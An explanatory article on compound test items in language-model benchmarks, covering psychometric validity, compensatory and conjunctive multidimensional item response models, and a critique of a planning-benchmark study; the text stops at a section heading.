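# Compound evaluation items: when one question tests several capacities of a language model at once

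## What a compound item is and why its failures are ambiguous

A compound item is a test question that requires several capacities together, such as knowledge of the world and arithmetic, but receives a single mark. Such questions appear in school exams and in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare language models (the programs behind chatbots). When a test-taker gets a compound item wrong, nobody can tell from the mark alone which capacity failed. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, encountered this problem first. It is slightly worse for researchers who test language models, because some of their questions ask a model about itself.

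Suppose a language model is asked, "How many years before your own training cutoff was iodine discovered?" The training cutoff is the date at which the model's training text ends. Answering requires a fact about the world (Bernard Courtois discovered iodine in 1811), a fact about the model itself (the year of its cutoff) and a subtraction. If the cutoff is in 2025, the correct answer is 214, which earns one mark, and any other answer earns zero.

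If the model answers 212, it may have made any one of three errors. It may have dated iodine to 1813, placed its own cutoff in 2023, or had both years right and subtracted incorrectly. The answer 212 fits all three explanations equally well, and a grader who records only "wrong" loses even that information. Each of the three parts can go right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, and the seven that include an error almost always score zero. The exceptions occur when errors cancel. For example, a model that dates iodine to 1809 and its cutoff to 2023 also arrives at 214 and is marked correct. A right answer is therefore not perfectly safe evidence that every part went right, although it takes a coincidence for errors to produce one.

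Asking more questions of the same form does not help much. If an evaluator asks about a hundred other discoveries instead of iodine, a model that misplaces its cutoff by two years will fail nearly all the questions, even if it knows the date of every discovery. The evaluator would be wrong to take that score as evidence that the model doesn't know the history of science.

### Items, demands and capacities

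An item is one scored question or task in a test. A capacity is something the test's designers want to measure, such as reasoning or world knowledge; psychometricians call it a construct. A demand is anything an item requires of whoever answers it, whether or not the designers want to measure it.

Besides the three demands above, the iodine question requires the model to read English, know what "training cutoff" means, commit to a number where it might otherwise reply that it is unsure of its cutoff, and write that number in a form the grading script accepts. Demands that the designers do not intend to measure are auxiliary demands. If they wanted to study only the model's knowledge of itself, the chemistry and the subtraction would be auxiliary too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, warns that unmeasured subtasks of this kind can confound a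 score. One of its examples is commonsense reasoning, where a model's reasoning is hard to separate from what it already knows.

A compound item has more than one substantial demand and a single mark. A pure item has, as nearly as possible, only one demand. "In what year did Courtois discover iodine?" comes close, and so does "What is 2025 minus 1811?", although both still require reading. Briggs and Wilson (2003), in *An Introduction to Multidimensional Measurement using Rasch Models*, point out that one can split any ability into components, and split those again, until there are as many abilities as items. Subtraction, for example, involves lining up digits and borrowing. They advise looking for the smallest number of abilities that are both statistically well defined and meaningful for the purpose at hand. Whether a demand is "substantial" is therefore a judgement about purpose, and it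 is hard to think of a sharper rule.

An item is compound only if it makes several demands and receives a single mark. Briggs and Wilson describe a science test that asks middle-school students to design an experiment to find out whether gasoline, electricity or natural gas is the most efficient way to power a car, and to explain how the data would settle the question. Graders gave each response two scores from 0 to 4, one for designing an investigation and one for handling evidence and tradeoffs. Across the study, 14 such tasks produced 34 separate scores. The car task makes several demands, but it would be a compound item only if graders gave it one overall mark. With two scores, a student who designs a good experiment but draws a poor conclusion from it gets a high score and a low one, so the teacher can see which part went wrong.

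### Double-barreled questions are a different fault

Survey researchers have long warned against something that looks similar. A double-barreled question touches on two issues but leaves room for one answer: "How satisfied are you with your pay and job conditions?" A worker who likes the pay and hates the conditions has no accurate reply to give, and the researcher cannot know which half a "fairly satisfied" refers to. The cure is to ask two questions. (Trial lawyers object to the same fault under the name "compound question", so the word has a different sense in court.)

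The iodine question is a single question with one right answer, and its parts are steps toward that answer. When a model gets it wrong, the evaluator knows which question the model was answering and is unsure only about which step failed.

Splitting it also has a drawback that splitting the survey question does not. A model might give 1811 when asked about iodine, give 2025 when asked about its cutoff, subtract correctly when given both numbers, and still answer 212 to the original question, because that question also requires identifying which facts are needed and combining them. An evaluator who asks only the parts will miss that failure.

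### Several abilities in a test, several abilities in an item

A test can cover many abilities without containing any compound items. In a between-item multidimensional test, each item measures only one ability, and separate groups of items measure separate abilities. In a within-item multidimensional test, one item can draw on several abilities. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) makes this distinction in the manual for ConQuest, its program for analysing test data, and credits it to Wang (1995) and to Adams, Wilson and Wang, in *The multidimensional random coefficients multinomial logit model* (1997).

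Adams and Wu's *The Mixed-Coefficients Multinomial Logit Model* illustrates the between-item and within-item versions with an imaginary test of nine items and three abilities. In the between-item version, each item measures only one ability, with three items per ability. In the within-item version, some items measure more than one ability. For example, item two measures both the first and the second.

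A test might have thirty items, of which ten ask for dates of discoveries, ten ask for facts about the model's own training, and ten are subtractions. If a model gets twenty right and misses the ten about its training, the diagnosis is fairly clear. If the test instead has thirty compound questions like the iodine one, and the model again gets twenty right, the evaluator can't group the misses by capacity, because no question tests one capacity separately.

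Designers do not always know which sort of test they have built. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability*, give the example of the GRE Subject Test in mathematics, an American exam for applicants to graduate school. Candidates whose first language is not English need at least two abilities, one to understand the question and one to solve it. Someone who thinks of it as a mathematics test would call its items pure. As Briggs and Wilson put it, designers may intend every item to measure the same single thing, but they always need to justify that, in theory and with data.

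### Measuring too much and measuring too little

Whether an extra demand spoils an item depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the capacity the testers say they are measuring. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, and named two major threats to it. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the capacity because the test also measures something else. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the capacity. Messick held that both occur in every assessment.

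The extra factor can lower or raise scores. Poor readers will score lower on a history exam written in dense prose than their knowledge of history deserves. A musician who happens to have practised the piece set for a sight-reading test will look better at sight-reading than they are. Similarly, a benchmark that reuses old exam questions may contain text the model was trained on, a risk that Bean and colleagues also raise. In the iodine case, if the operator's instructions state the model's cutoff, the model can copy the year, so a right answer is no longer evidence of self-knowledge.

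Which capacities count as extra is debatable, because it depends on what the test is meant to measure. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which one might well call irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader goal, "mathematical power", which includes communication, so the skill belongs in a test of that. Similarly, if the iodine question is meant to test knowledge of chemistry's history, the cutoff and the subtraction are extra. If it is meant to test whether the model can place itself in time relative to events in the world, all three parts arguably belong, and failing any of them is a real failure of that capacity, though the wrong answer alone still doesn't show which part failed.

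*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies both threats to tests of language models' capabilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) states that a benchmark should not measure capabilities unrelated to its target, and that many current ones do. The aim is reasonable, but taken literally it would rule out every benchmark, since all of them need some wording and some answer format. Pursuing it too hard can also bring on the opposite threat.

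Reducing the iodine question to "In what year does your training data end?" removes the chemistry and the arithmetic, but it also removes any evidence about whether the model can use the year. The model might produce "2025" as a stock phrase learned in training and then, two sentences later, treat the events of 2024 as still to come. If the evaluator wanted to know whether the model has a working understanding of its own position in time, the simpler question provides less evidence than the compound one.

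Questionnaire designers face the same trade-off. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory ‘Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice’ (KAP) Scale* (2026) describes a survey of dental technicians' attitudes to environmentally friendly work. Four of its items had reversed wording, so that agreement meant a less favourable attitude. Their correlations with the rest of the attitude items ranged from 0.109 to 0.438, compared with 0.816 to 0.899 for the positively worded items. This pattern is typical of respondents reacting to the wording rather than the content. Dropping the four items improved the scale's statistics, but they were the ones about the financial and practical burdens of environmentally friendly work, so the shortened scale covered less of the attitude it was meant to measure. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (2022) argues more generally that people who build tests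 put too much weight on how closely the items agree with one another, and that this reduces validity.

Making a task realistic does not guarantee that its failures will be unambiguous. Designers often defend a lifelike task as "authentic", meaning that it leaves out nothing important, or as "direct", meaning that it adds nothing irrelevant. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* treats both words as claims about validity that designers still need to support with evidence.

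### The formula for a single ability

Psychometricians often analyse test answers with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. The simpler versions assume that one ability lies behind every answer. A widely used one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the test-taker answers correctly. The ability, $\theta$, is latent, meaning it cannot be observed directly. Analysts estimate it from the pattern of right and wrong answers, usually on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination, $a$, determines how steeply that probability rises with ability near $b$.

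Suppose the iodine question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5 (invented numbers again). For a model of average ability, $\theta = 0$, the exponent is $-1.5 \times (0-1) = 1.5$. Since $\exp(1.5)$ is about 4.48, the chance of a right answer is $1/5.48$, or about 18%. At $\theta = 1$ it is 50%, and at $\theta = 2$ it is 82%. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the chances at 0 and 2 would be 38% and 62%, so the item would be little help in telling a weak model from a strong one.

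The formula has only one ability parameter, $\theta$. Suppose one model knows its dates but is wrong about its cutoff, and another has the opposite weakness. Both get the iodine question wrong, and if the rest of their answers also match, both receive the same estimated ability. That estimate measures how well a model does whatever the items require. Calling it "reasoning" or "self-knowledge" is the evaluator's choice, and the formula does not support it. Some versions of the formula include several abilities, but they need a further assumption about how the abilities combine.

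Item statistics may not expose the problem either. *Item Discrimination: When More Is Worse* argues that high discrimination can be a symptom of an item also measuring an unwanted ability that correlates with the intended one. Test builders who routinely treat the most discriminating items as the best can therefore favor flawed items. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure knowledge of the history of science, and the models that know more dates also tend to be better at subtraction and surer of their own cutoff. The iodine question could then separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than a plain question about 1811 would, and an evaluator selecting items by discrimination would choose the compound item over the pure one.

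## How several abilities combine to produce one answer

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) extends the one-ability formula by giving each test-taker several latent abilities, so it needs a rule for combining them into one probability of a right answer. Psychometricians mostly use one of two rules. Under the compensatory rule, abilities add together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Under the conjunctive rule, which many authors call noncompensatory, a right answer requires success on every ability the question needs.

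*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) illustrates the conjunctive rule with the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A student must be able to handle both fractions and equations to solve it, and skill at one doesn't make up for lacking the other. The iodine question looks similar, since a model can't work out its cutoff year from chemistry, however much chemistry it knows.

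One ability can more plausibly compensate for another when there is a second way to reach the answer. A student who has forgotten a formula, for example, may be able to derive it. The iodine question also allows this to a small extent, because a model that is unsure of its cutoff might infer it from the latest events it remembers, using knowledge of the world to make up for missing knowledge of itself. So it isn't always obvious which rule applies to an item.

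### The two formulas

Let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+\exp(-x))$, the S-shaped curve from the one-ability formula. With two abilities, the compensatory rule is

$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)$$

The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ determine how much each ability matters for the item, and $d$ is a single difficulty for the item as a whole. The conjunctive rule is

$$P = \sigma(a_1(\theta_1 - b_1)) \times \sigma(a_2(\theta_2 - b_2))$$

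In one model of a question that tests two abilities, each ability has its own difficulty, and the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of success on each ability. The chance of a right answer can therefore never be higher than the smaller of those two chances, as Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990) note in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*.

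A test-taker with abilities 2 and −2 is two standard deviations above average at one skill and two below at the other. With both weights at 1 and all difficulties at zero, the compensatory rule gives a probability of a correct answer of $\sigma(2-2) = 0.50$. The conjunctive rule gives $\sigma(2) \times \sigma(-2) = 0.881 \times 0.119$, or about 0.105.

Some of that gap arises because the conjunctive item is harder for nearly everyone at zero difficulty, not because abilities are uneven. Someone average at both abilities has only a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of answering correctly. Lowering both conjunctive difficulties to −0.88 makes the comparison fairer by returning the average test-taker's chance to 0.50.

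| Abilities | Compensatory | Conjunctive, zero difficulties | Conjunctive, made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.23 |

After this adjustment, the rules give roughly the same results for test-takers who are equally strong or equally weak in both abilities, but they still give very different results for a test-taker who is strong in one and weak in the other.

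Nature need not choose either extreme. Spray and colleagues wrote a more general formula that contains both:

$$P = \frac{e^{f_1+f_2}}{1 + e^{f_1+f_2} + \mu\,(e^{f_1}+e^{f_2})}, \qquad f_k = a_k(\theta_k - b_k)$$

Setting $\mu$ to 0 gives the compensatory rule, setting it to 1 gives the conjunctive one, and values in between give partial compensation. For the test-taker with abilities of 2 and −2, with zero difficulties, the chance of a correct answer is 0.50 at $\mu = 0$, 0.36 at $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.17 at $\mu = 0.5$, so even a small departure from pure addition considerably lowers an uneven test-taker's chance.

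### The iodine question under the conjunctive rule

Suppose a model gives the right date for a discovery on 90% of attempts, subtracts correctly on 95% and states its own cutoff correctly on 60%. These numbers are invented. The same model can give different cutoffs on different attempts because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, and we ignore the rare errors that cancel out, the model answers correctly on 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 51.3% of attempts and incorrectly on the other 48.7%.

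| What went wrong | Chance | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cutoff | 0.342 | 70% |
| Only the date of the discovery | 0.057 | 12% |
| Only the subtraction | 0.027 | 6% |
| More than one part | 0.061 | 13% |

(The shares add to 101% because of rounding.) An evaluator who knew the three rates could make a good guess about why any particular answer failed, since the cutoff is wrong in 82% of failures, but the 51.3% score alone isn't enough to make that guess. A second model that gets the date right 60% of the time and its cutoff right 90% of the time also scores 51.3%, and 70% of its failures are due to the chemistry alone. A third model that gets each part right 80% of the time scores 51.2% and has no weak part.

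The difference between the first two models matters to anyone trying to improve them. Teaching both models their cutoffs perfectly would raise the first model's score to 85.5% but the second's only to 57%. The same arithmetic applies to multi-hop questions, which require chaining one fact to another.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the model misreads the question on some attempts, all three parts may go wrong together. At one extreme, the date and the subtraction fail only when the cutoff is also wrong, and the model succeeds 60% of the time. At the other extreme, no two parts ever fail together, and the model succeeds only 45% of the time. The same three success rates are therefore compatible with any total from 45% to 60%, and the more the failures overlap, the more often a wrong answer has more than one failed part.

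Abilities can also be correlated across models. Suppose one model has a 90% success rate on both the date and the cutoff, another has 50% on both, and the two parts are independent within each model. Ignoring the subtraction, the models succeed on 81% and 25% of attempts, an average of 53%. But each part has an average success rate of 70%, and 0.70 × 0.70 is only 49%. The extra four points come entirely from pooling a strong model with a weak one, though someone who multiplied the averages might conclude that the parts help each other.

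### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

It can be hard to tell from a table of right and wrong answers which rule produced it, as Spray and colleagues found in 1990 using simulated data. They set up a 20-item test under the compensatory rule, then chose difficulties and weights for the conjunctive rule that matched it as closely as possible, so that the same proportion of test-takers would answer each item correctly under either rule.

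The two versions of the test produced almost the same distribution of total scores. For no score did the predicted share of test-takers differ by more than 0.015. To tell the distributions apart reliably, a researcher would need at least 1,678 scores from each version if the two abilities were uncorrelated, and 15,311 if their correlation were 0.75. (This is for a 1% significance level and a 95% chance of detecting the difference.)

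Individual items were a little more informative. Spray and colleagues calculated how often an ideal judge with all the relevant information would correctly identify which rule had produced a response. The judge was never right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates of $\mu$ from simulated responses were also near the correct value of 0 or 1, but became noisier as the correlation between abilities rose. They concluded that the differences were real but too small to matter in practice.

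DeMars (2016), in *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models*, similarly found that the models recovered test-takers' abilities about equally well whichever rule had generated the data. This is because the rules give different results mainly for test-takers with uneven abilities, as the table of abilities above shows. When abilities are correlated, there are few such test-takers, so they barely affect an average over everyone.

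That is more reassuring for an exam board grading thousands of fairly ordinary students than for someone diagnosing one language model, because the diagnosis is meant to detect uneven abilities.

### What goes wrong with the wrong rule

The compensatory rule is the default, largely because it is easier to fit. Tamano and Mochihashi (2026), in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, cite earlier work in which the conjunctive rule needed large samples and still gave less precise estimates. In *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018) analysed 4,716 students' answers to a physics test. They wanted a separate difficulty for each ability, which the compensatory rule does not provide, but their attempt to fit the conjunctive rule did not converge, so they used the compensatory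 one.

Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi examined how substituting the compensatory rule for the conjunctive rule affects skill estimates. They simulated a million learners with two uncorrelated skills taking a test of 120 problems. Ten required only the first skill, ten required only the second, and the other hundred required both under the conjunctive rule. They then fitted the compensatory rule to the answers and compared the estimated skills with the true ones.

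The fit underestimated the stronger skill of learners who were in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other. The underestimate averaged 0.39 standard deviations when the stronger skill was the first and 0.44 when it was the second. The fit estimated their weaker skill almost exactly right. It slightly overestimated learners who were below average on both skills, by up to 0.2 standard deviations. The twenty pure problems did not prevent either error.

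A compensatory fit can underestimate the skill a learner is good at. Suppose a problem is easy on the first skill and hard on the second. For most learners, success depends almost entirely on the second skill, so the fit gives that skill a large weight. The fitted rule therefore predicts success for a learner who is excellent at the second skill and very poor at the first, but this learner keeps failing for lack of the first skill. Matching these failures requires a lower estimate of the learner's ability, and lowering the estimate of the heavily weighted second skill does the most to close the gap.

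If compound questions like the iodine one followed the conjunctive rule, a model that knows the history of science very well but its own training cutoff badly could get them wrong. An analyst using the compensatory rule would then conclude that its chemistry was mediocre.

The usual warning signs don't help much here, because the error bars look fine even when the estimated abilities are wrong. In a further simulation, Tamano and colleagues checked the standard formula for the uncertainty of the items' difficulties and weights. The formula assumes that the analyst has chosen the right rule, but its results differed from the correct ones by less than 1.5% on average.

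How much this matters depends on how many test-takers are uneven, meaning much stronger in one ability than the other. Buchholz and Hartig (2018), in *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions*, found negligible effects when the two abilities were normally distributed, but large underestimates for uneven test-takers when abilities were uniformly distributed. Tamano and colleagues add that the problem is rarer when skills are correlated, but any uneven student in an entrance exam would still get an unfair estimate. They expect the reverse mistake, fitting the conjunctive rule to compensatory data, to overestimate the weaker skill, but they haven't tested this.

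Developers can train a language model heavily on one skill and neglect another, so models with uneven skills may be fairly common. There is no particular reason to expect language models to resemble a population of students in this respect.

Skill estimates can be far off and still rank learners in roughly the right order. Tamano and Mochihashi simulated 1,000 learners whose two skills changed as they practised, again under the conjunctive rule. A compensatory fit's estimates were off by 1.19 on average, mostly because they were far too low, compared with 0.35 for a conjunctive fit. But they still had a correlation of 0.81 with the true skills, not much worse than the conjunctive fit's 0.86. With 100 skills, the correlations were 0.59 for the compensatory fit and 0.80 for the conjunctive fit. So when only two skills are involved, a leaderboard of language models might look much the same under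 either rule, even if the compensatory fit wrongly showed a model to be weak at one of them.

### A test on language models

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these methods to ask whether planning in language models is one ability or several. They used ACPBench-Hard, a planning benchmark with eight tasks of 130 puzzles each. Some tasks are local, such as listing the currently possible actions or the changes an action causes. Others require thinking about everything that could ever happen, such as naming an action that can never become possible.

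The researchers tested six Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, three Gemma 4 models and two Granite 3.3 models, all with weights that anyone can download. They ran each model under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step before answering, and working as an agent that could keep notes in files, including lists of situations already visited and dead ends. Each combination of model and condition counted as one test-taker. The statistical comparison below comes from an earlier round of the study, which had nine models and therefore 27 test-takers.

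Huang and colleagues compared seven descriptions of the answers using three measures, for which lower values are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are lower when the fit is closer, but they add a penalty for each parameter. Held-out loss measures how badly a description fitted to four fifths of the answers predicts the remaining fifth.

| Abilities | Rule | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Held-out loss |
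|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,089 | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 | 0.3571 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 2,178 | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 | 0.3528 |
| 2 | Conjunctive | 2,178 | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 | 0.3249 |
| 3 | Compensatory | 3,267 | 25,070.6 | 25,714.9 | 0.3518 |
| 3 | Conjunctive | 3,267 | 22,823.8 | 23,468.1 | 0.3208 |
| 4 | Compensatory | 4,356 | 27,170.9 | 28,030.0 | 0.3522 |
| 4 | Conjunctive | 4,356 | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 | 0.3194 |

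The statistical model with two abilities and the conjunctive rule had the lowest AIC and BIC. Models with three or four abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better, but most of the improvement came from adding the second ability. Huang and colleagues concluded that planning involves two abilities and that strength in one cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because of how they set up the compensatory rule. Their version has no weights:

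$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d)$$

Only the sum of the two abilities affects the answer, so writing that sum as $\Theta$ gives the one-ability formula again, with redundant parameters. As expected, held-out loss is only slightly lower with two abilities (0.3528) than with one (0.3571). The small difference probably arises because the fitting method constrains a sum of two abilities less tightly than a single ability.

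Suppose one model has abilities of 2 and −2 and another has −2 and 2. Without weights, the abilities sum to zero for both models, so the compensatory rule must give them equal chances on every puzzle. This is wrong if some puzzles depend only on the first ability and others only on the second. The conjunctive rule can handle such puzzles because it can make an item so easy on one ability that only the other matters. On an item that depends only on the first ability, it would give the two models chances of 88% and 12%, and so would a compensatory rule with weights of 1 and 0. The comparison therefore supports the idea that different puzzles depend on different abilities, but it does not show that any single puzzle requires both.

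The natural test would be to fit a weighted compensatory rule, like the one Stewart and colleagues used for physics. The planning study doesn't report such a fit in its main text or appendices. The appendices report that shuffling the task labels or the answers 1,000 times always made the fit worse, which is good evidence that the answers have real structure but doesn't show how the abilities combine. Even with a compensatory fit, 27 test-takers may be too few to tell the two rules apart, because the rules look similar even in simulations with thousands.

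The AIC and BIC columns are also less reliable than they appear. AIC adds two points per parameter, so the redundant half of the two-ability compensatory description adds about 2,178 points to its score. Without that penalty, its AIC would be about 20,855, lower than the conjunctive description's. BIC's penalty depends on the sample size, and the gap between the two columns implies a sample size of 9, which is the number of models rather than the number of test-takers. With the 27 test-takers as the sample size, BIC would prefer a single ability, at about 22,656 to 23,801. Held-out loss has neither problem, and on that measure the conjunctive description improves on one ability by about 9%. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't report how much this figure varied between the fifths of the data.

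### What the two planning abilities respond to

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning and the second structural enumeration. Operational reasoning mattered most for the local tasks, and structural enumeration mattered most for questions about what is reachable at all. In a regression across models and conditions, each unit of log model size was associated with an increase of 4.34 in operational reasoning but only 0.07 in structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning was associated with an increase of 1.81 in operational reasoning and a decrease of 0.39 in structural enumeration. For note-keeping, the increase was 1.97 and the decrease 1.19.

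This contrast would probably hold under a weighted compensatory rule, since it requires only that different tasks respond differently. The evidence is limited, however, because the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters and none of the leading companies' closed models were included. Also, on the task of naming an impossible action, models were right only about 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. When nearly all answers are wrong, the scores give little information about which models are improving, so some of the flatness may be a floor effect.

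The study also found evidence that the questions test a third ability, turning an internal representation into a correct output. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the Qwen models' internal activity to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements. On questions about the effects of an action, the classifier was right and the model's statement wrong in 45% of cases. A classifier may pick up information that the model never uses, so these results don't prove that the models "knew" the answers. But they suggest that some failures occur between the internal representation and the output, and right-or-wrong scoring counts those as failures of planning.

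Intervening on the puzzles gives better evidence about their parts than comparing formulas does. For questions about which facts can ever become true, Huang and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a verified list of all such facts, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a list altered to support the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points. A list of only about half the facts lowered accuracy to 37%. When they re-estimated the model's abilities with the full list, the estimate for structural enumeration rose, while the estimate for operational reasoning stayed about the same.

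The same help had little effect on the other two structural tasks. Accuracy went from 54% to 52% on facts that every successful plan must pass through, and from 7% to 10% on impossible actions. Either enumeration was not the main obstacle in these tasks, or the model couldn't use the list.

Even on the task where the list helped, adding more detail to it left accuracy at 70%. The conjunctive rule would predict such a ceiling, because once the list provides the enumeration, the remaining demands limit accuracy. But a model that sometimes misreads long lists would also hit a ceiling, and the original puzzle did not require reading a list.

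## What a single score means when the items are mixed

Most benchmarks report one score per model. When the questions are compound, that score measures a mix of abilities, and the weight of each ability depends on which questions the evaluator chose. Two unchanged models can therefore swap places on a leaderboard if the evaluator chooses different questions.

Suppose model A has a knowledge ability of 2 and a reasoning ability of 0, and model B has the reverse. Under the compensatory rule, a question with weights of 1 for knowledge and 0.5 for reasoning gives A a weighted sum of 2 and B a weighted sum of 1. If the question's difficulty is 1.5, A has a $\sigma(2-1.5) = 62\%$ chance of answering correctly and B has a $\sigma(1-1.5) = 38\%$ chance. If the weights are swapped, B has the 62% chance and A has the 38% chance. If both weights are 1, both models have a 62% chance.

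A test that combines knowledge-heavy questions, weighted (1, 0.5), with reasoning-heavy ones, weighted (0.5, 1), can put either model first:

| Knowledge-heavy questions | Reasoning-heavy questions | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| 70 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 | 38 | 62 |

Two models can swap places like this only if each is better than the other at something. A model that is better at both knowledge and reasoning has the higher expected score whatever the mix, as long as no question has a negative weight. A new model's large lead over a much older one is therefore fairly safe to interpret, but a narrow gap between two current models may just reflect the choice of questions.

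Under the conjunctive rule, the difficulty of each part can act like a weight. Suppose A's abilities are 2 for dates of discoveries and 0 for its own training cutoff, B's are the reverse, and both models subtract perfectly. If an evaluator asks about obscure discoveries but accepts any cutoff within a few years, the difficulties might be 1 for the date and −3 for the cutoff. A would be right 70% of the time and B 27%. Asking about famous discoveries and requiring the exact cutoff could reverse the ranking.

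### The reference composite

A one-ability model fitted to mixed items measures a blend of abilities that psychometricians call the reference composite. Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, explain it geometrically. Each test-taker is a point on a plane, with knowledge on the horizontal axis and reasoning on the vertical axis. A pure knowledge question separates test-takers best along the horizontal axis, and a question that weights both abilities equally separates them best along a 45° diagonal. Fitting a one-ability model amounts to drawing one line through the plane and placing each test-taker at the nearest point on it. The line's direction is the reference composite.

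Wang worked out the direction in 1985. It comes from the matrix

$$L'A'AL$$

Here $A$ is the table of weights, with one row per item, and $L$ is a matrix calculated from the variances and correlation of the abilities among the test-takers. The reference composite is the leading eigenvector of the matrix above, roughly the direction in which the items together separate these test-takers most. Since $L$ depends on the test-takers, the same questions can measure different blends of abilities in different populations.

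Ackerman and Ma illustrate this with two items, one weighted (1.3, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 1.3). The line lay 29° from the first ability's axis in a group whose first ability had twice the variance of the second, and 61° from it in a group with the variances reversed. They also show that two people's order on one group's line could be reversed on the other's.

For language models, the population is whatever set of models the evaluator includes. Adding many models that differ widely in reasoning but little in knowledge would make the ability scale reflect reasoning more, even if the questions stayed the same. A model's estimated ability could then change even though its percentage of correct answers would not.

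The reference composite also affects which questions seem to discriminate well. Ackerman and Ma calculated how a one-ability model would describe 19 items, each equally discriminating in its own direction, with directions spread evenly from 0° to 90°. When the two abilities were uncorrelated and varied equally, estimated discrimination was lowest, at 0.52, for items that needed only one ability, compared with 0.66 for an item that needed both equally.

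This matters for adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers and favor informative questions. Ackerman (1991), in *The use of unidimensional parameter estimates of multidimensional items in adaptive testing*, found that items close to the overall blend of abilities received higher discrimination estimates, so an adaptive test would be more likely to use them. Fitting a one-ability model therefore tended to "filter out" evidence of several abilities.

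### Why a good fit does not show a single ability

Evaluators can check how well a one-ability model fits the answers, but a good fit shows only that one blend of skills is enough to describe them. Reckase (1989), in *The Interpretation and Application of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, starts the argument with a single item. However many skills the item requires, test-takers can be ordered by one number each, their chance of answering it correctly. A one-item test is therefore always one-dimensional in the statistical sense.

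When a second item is added, each item has lines on the plane of abilities that join the points where test-takers have the same chance of success on it. If the two items have the same lines, any two people who are tied on the first item are also tied on the second, so one number per person is still enough. This holds for any number of items. In 1988, Reckase, Ackerman and Carlson used this idea to describe how to build a one-dimensional test from items that each require several abilities, by selecting items that all measure the same blend.

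If a test has a hundred questions, all with weights of 1 and 1, a one-ability model fits perfectly, but models A and B get the same estimate and nothing in their answers shows which ability each one lacks. (Under the conjunctive rule, questions generally have the same lines only if each part is equally difficult in every question, so a test of varied iodine questions would be one-dimensional only approximately.)

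Data can also look one-dimensional because the test-takers differ in only one way. Ackerman and Ma describe mathematics story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders can't read the problems well, so fourth graders' answers depend on both reading and mathematics. Fifth graders who read well differ mainly in mathematics, so the same problems may look one-dimensional. Similarly, if every language model in a study subtracts perfectly, subtraction doesn't contribute to the differences between their scores, even though every iodine question requires it. Adding a few small models that subtract badly could make a second dimension appear.

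Statistical tests of dimensionality can also disagree with expert judgement. Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, analysed 6,000 students' answers to a 35-item mathematics test from Alberta. Two experienced reviewers had judged that all the items measured general mathematical ability and six also measured spatial ability. But a standard index of multidimensionality was 0.13, within the range considered weak (0.10 to 0.50), and neither of two grouping methods put the six items in a group of their own. The reviewers may have overestimated the spatial demand, or the students who were good at mathematics may also have been good at spatial tasks, and the answers alone can't distinguish these explanations.

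The opposite error is to treat finding two dimensions as proof of two abilities. Factor analysis, the traditional method, groups items whose answers are correlated. Ackerman and colleagues warn that the items in a group may be similar in difficulty rather than measure the same ability.

### When the blend changes along the scale

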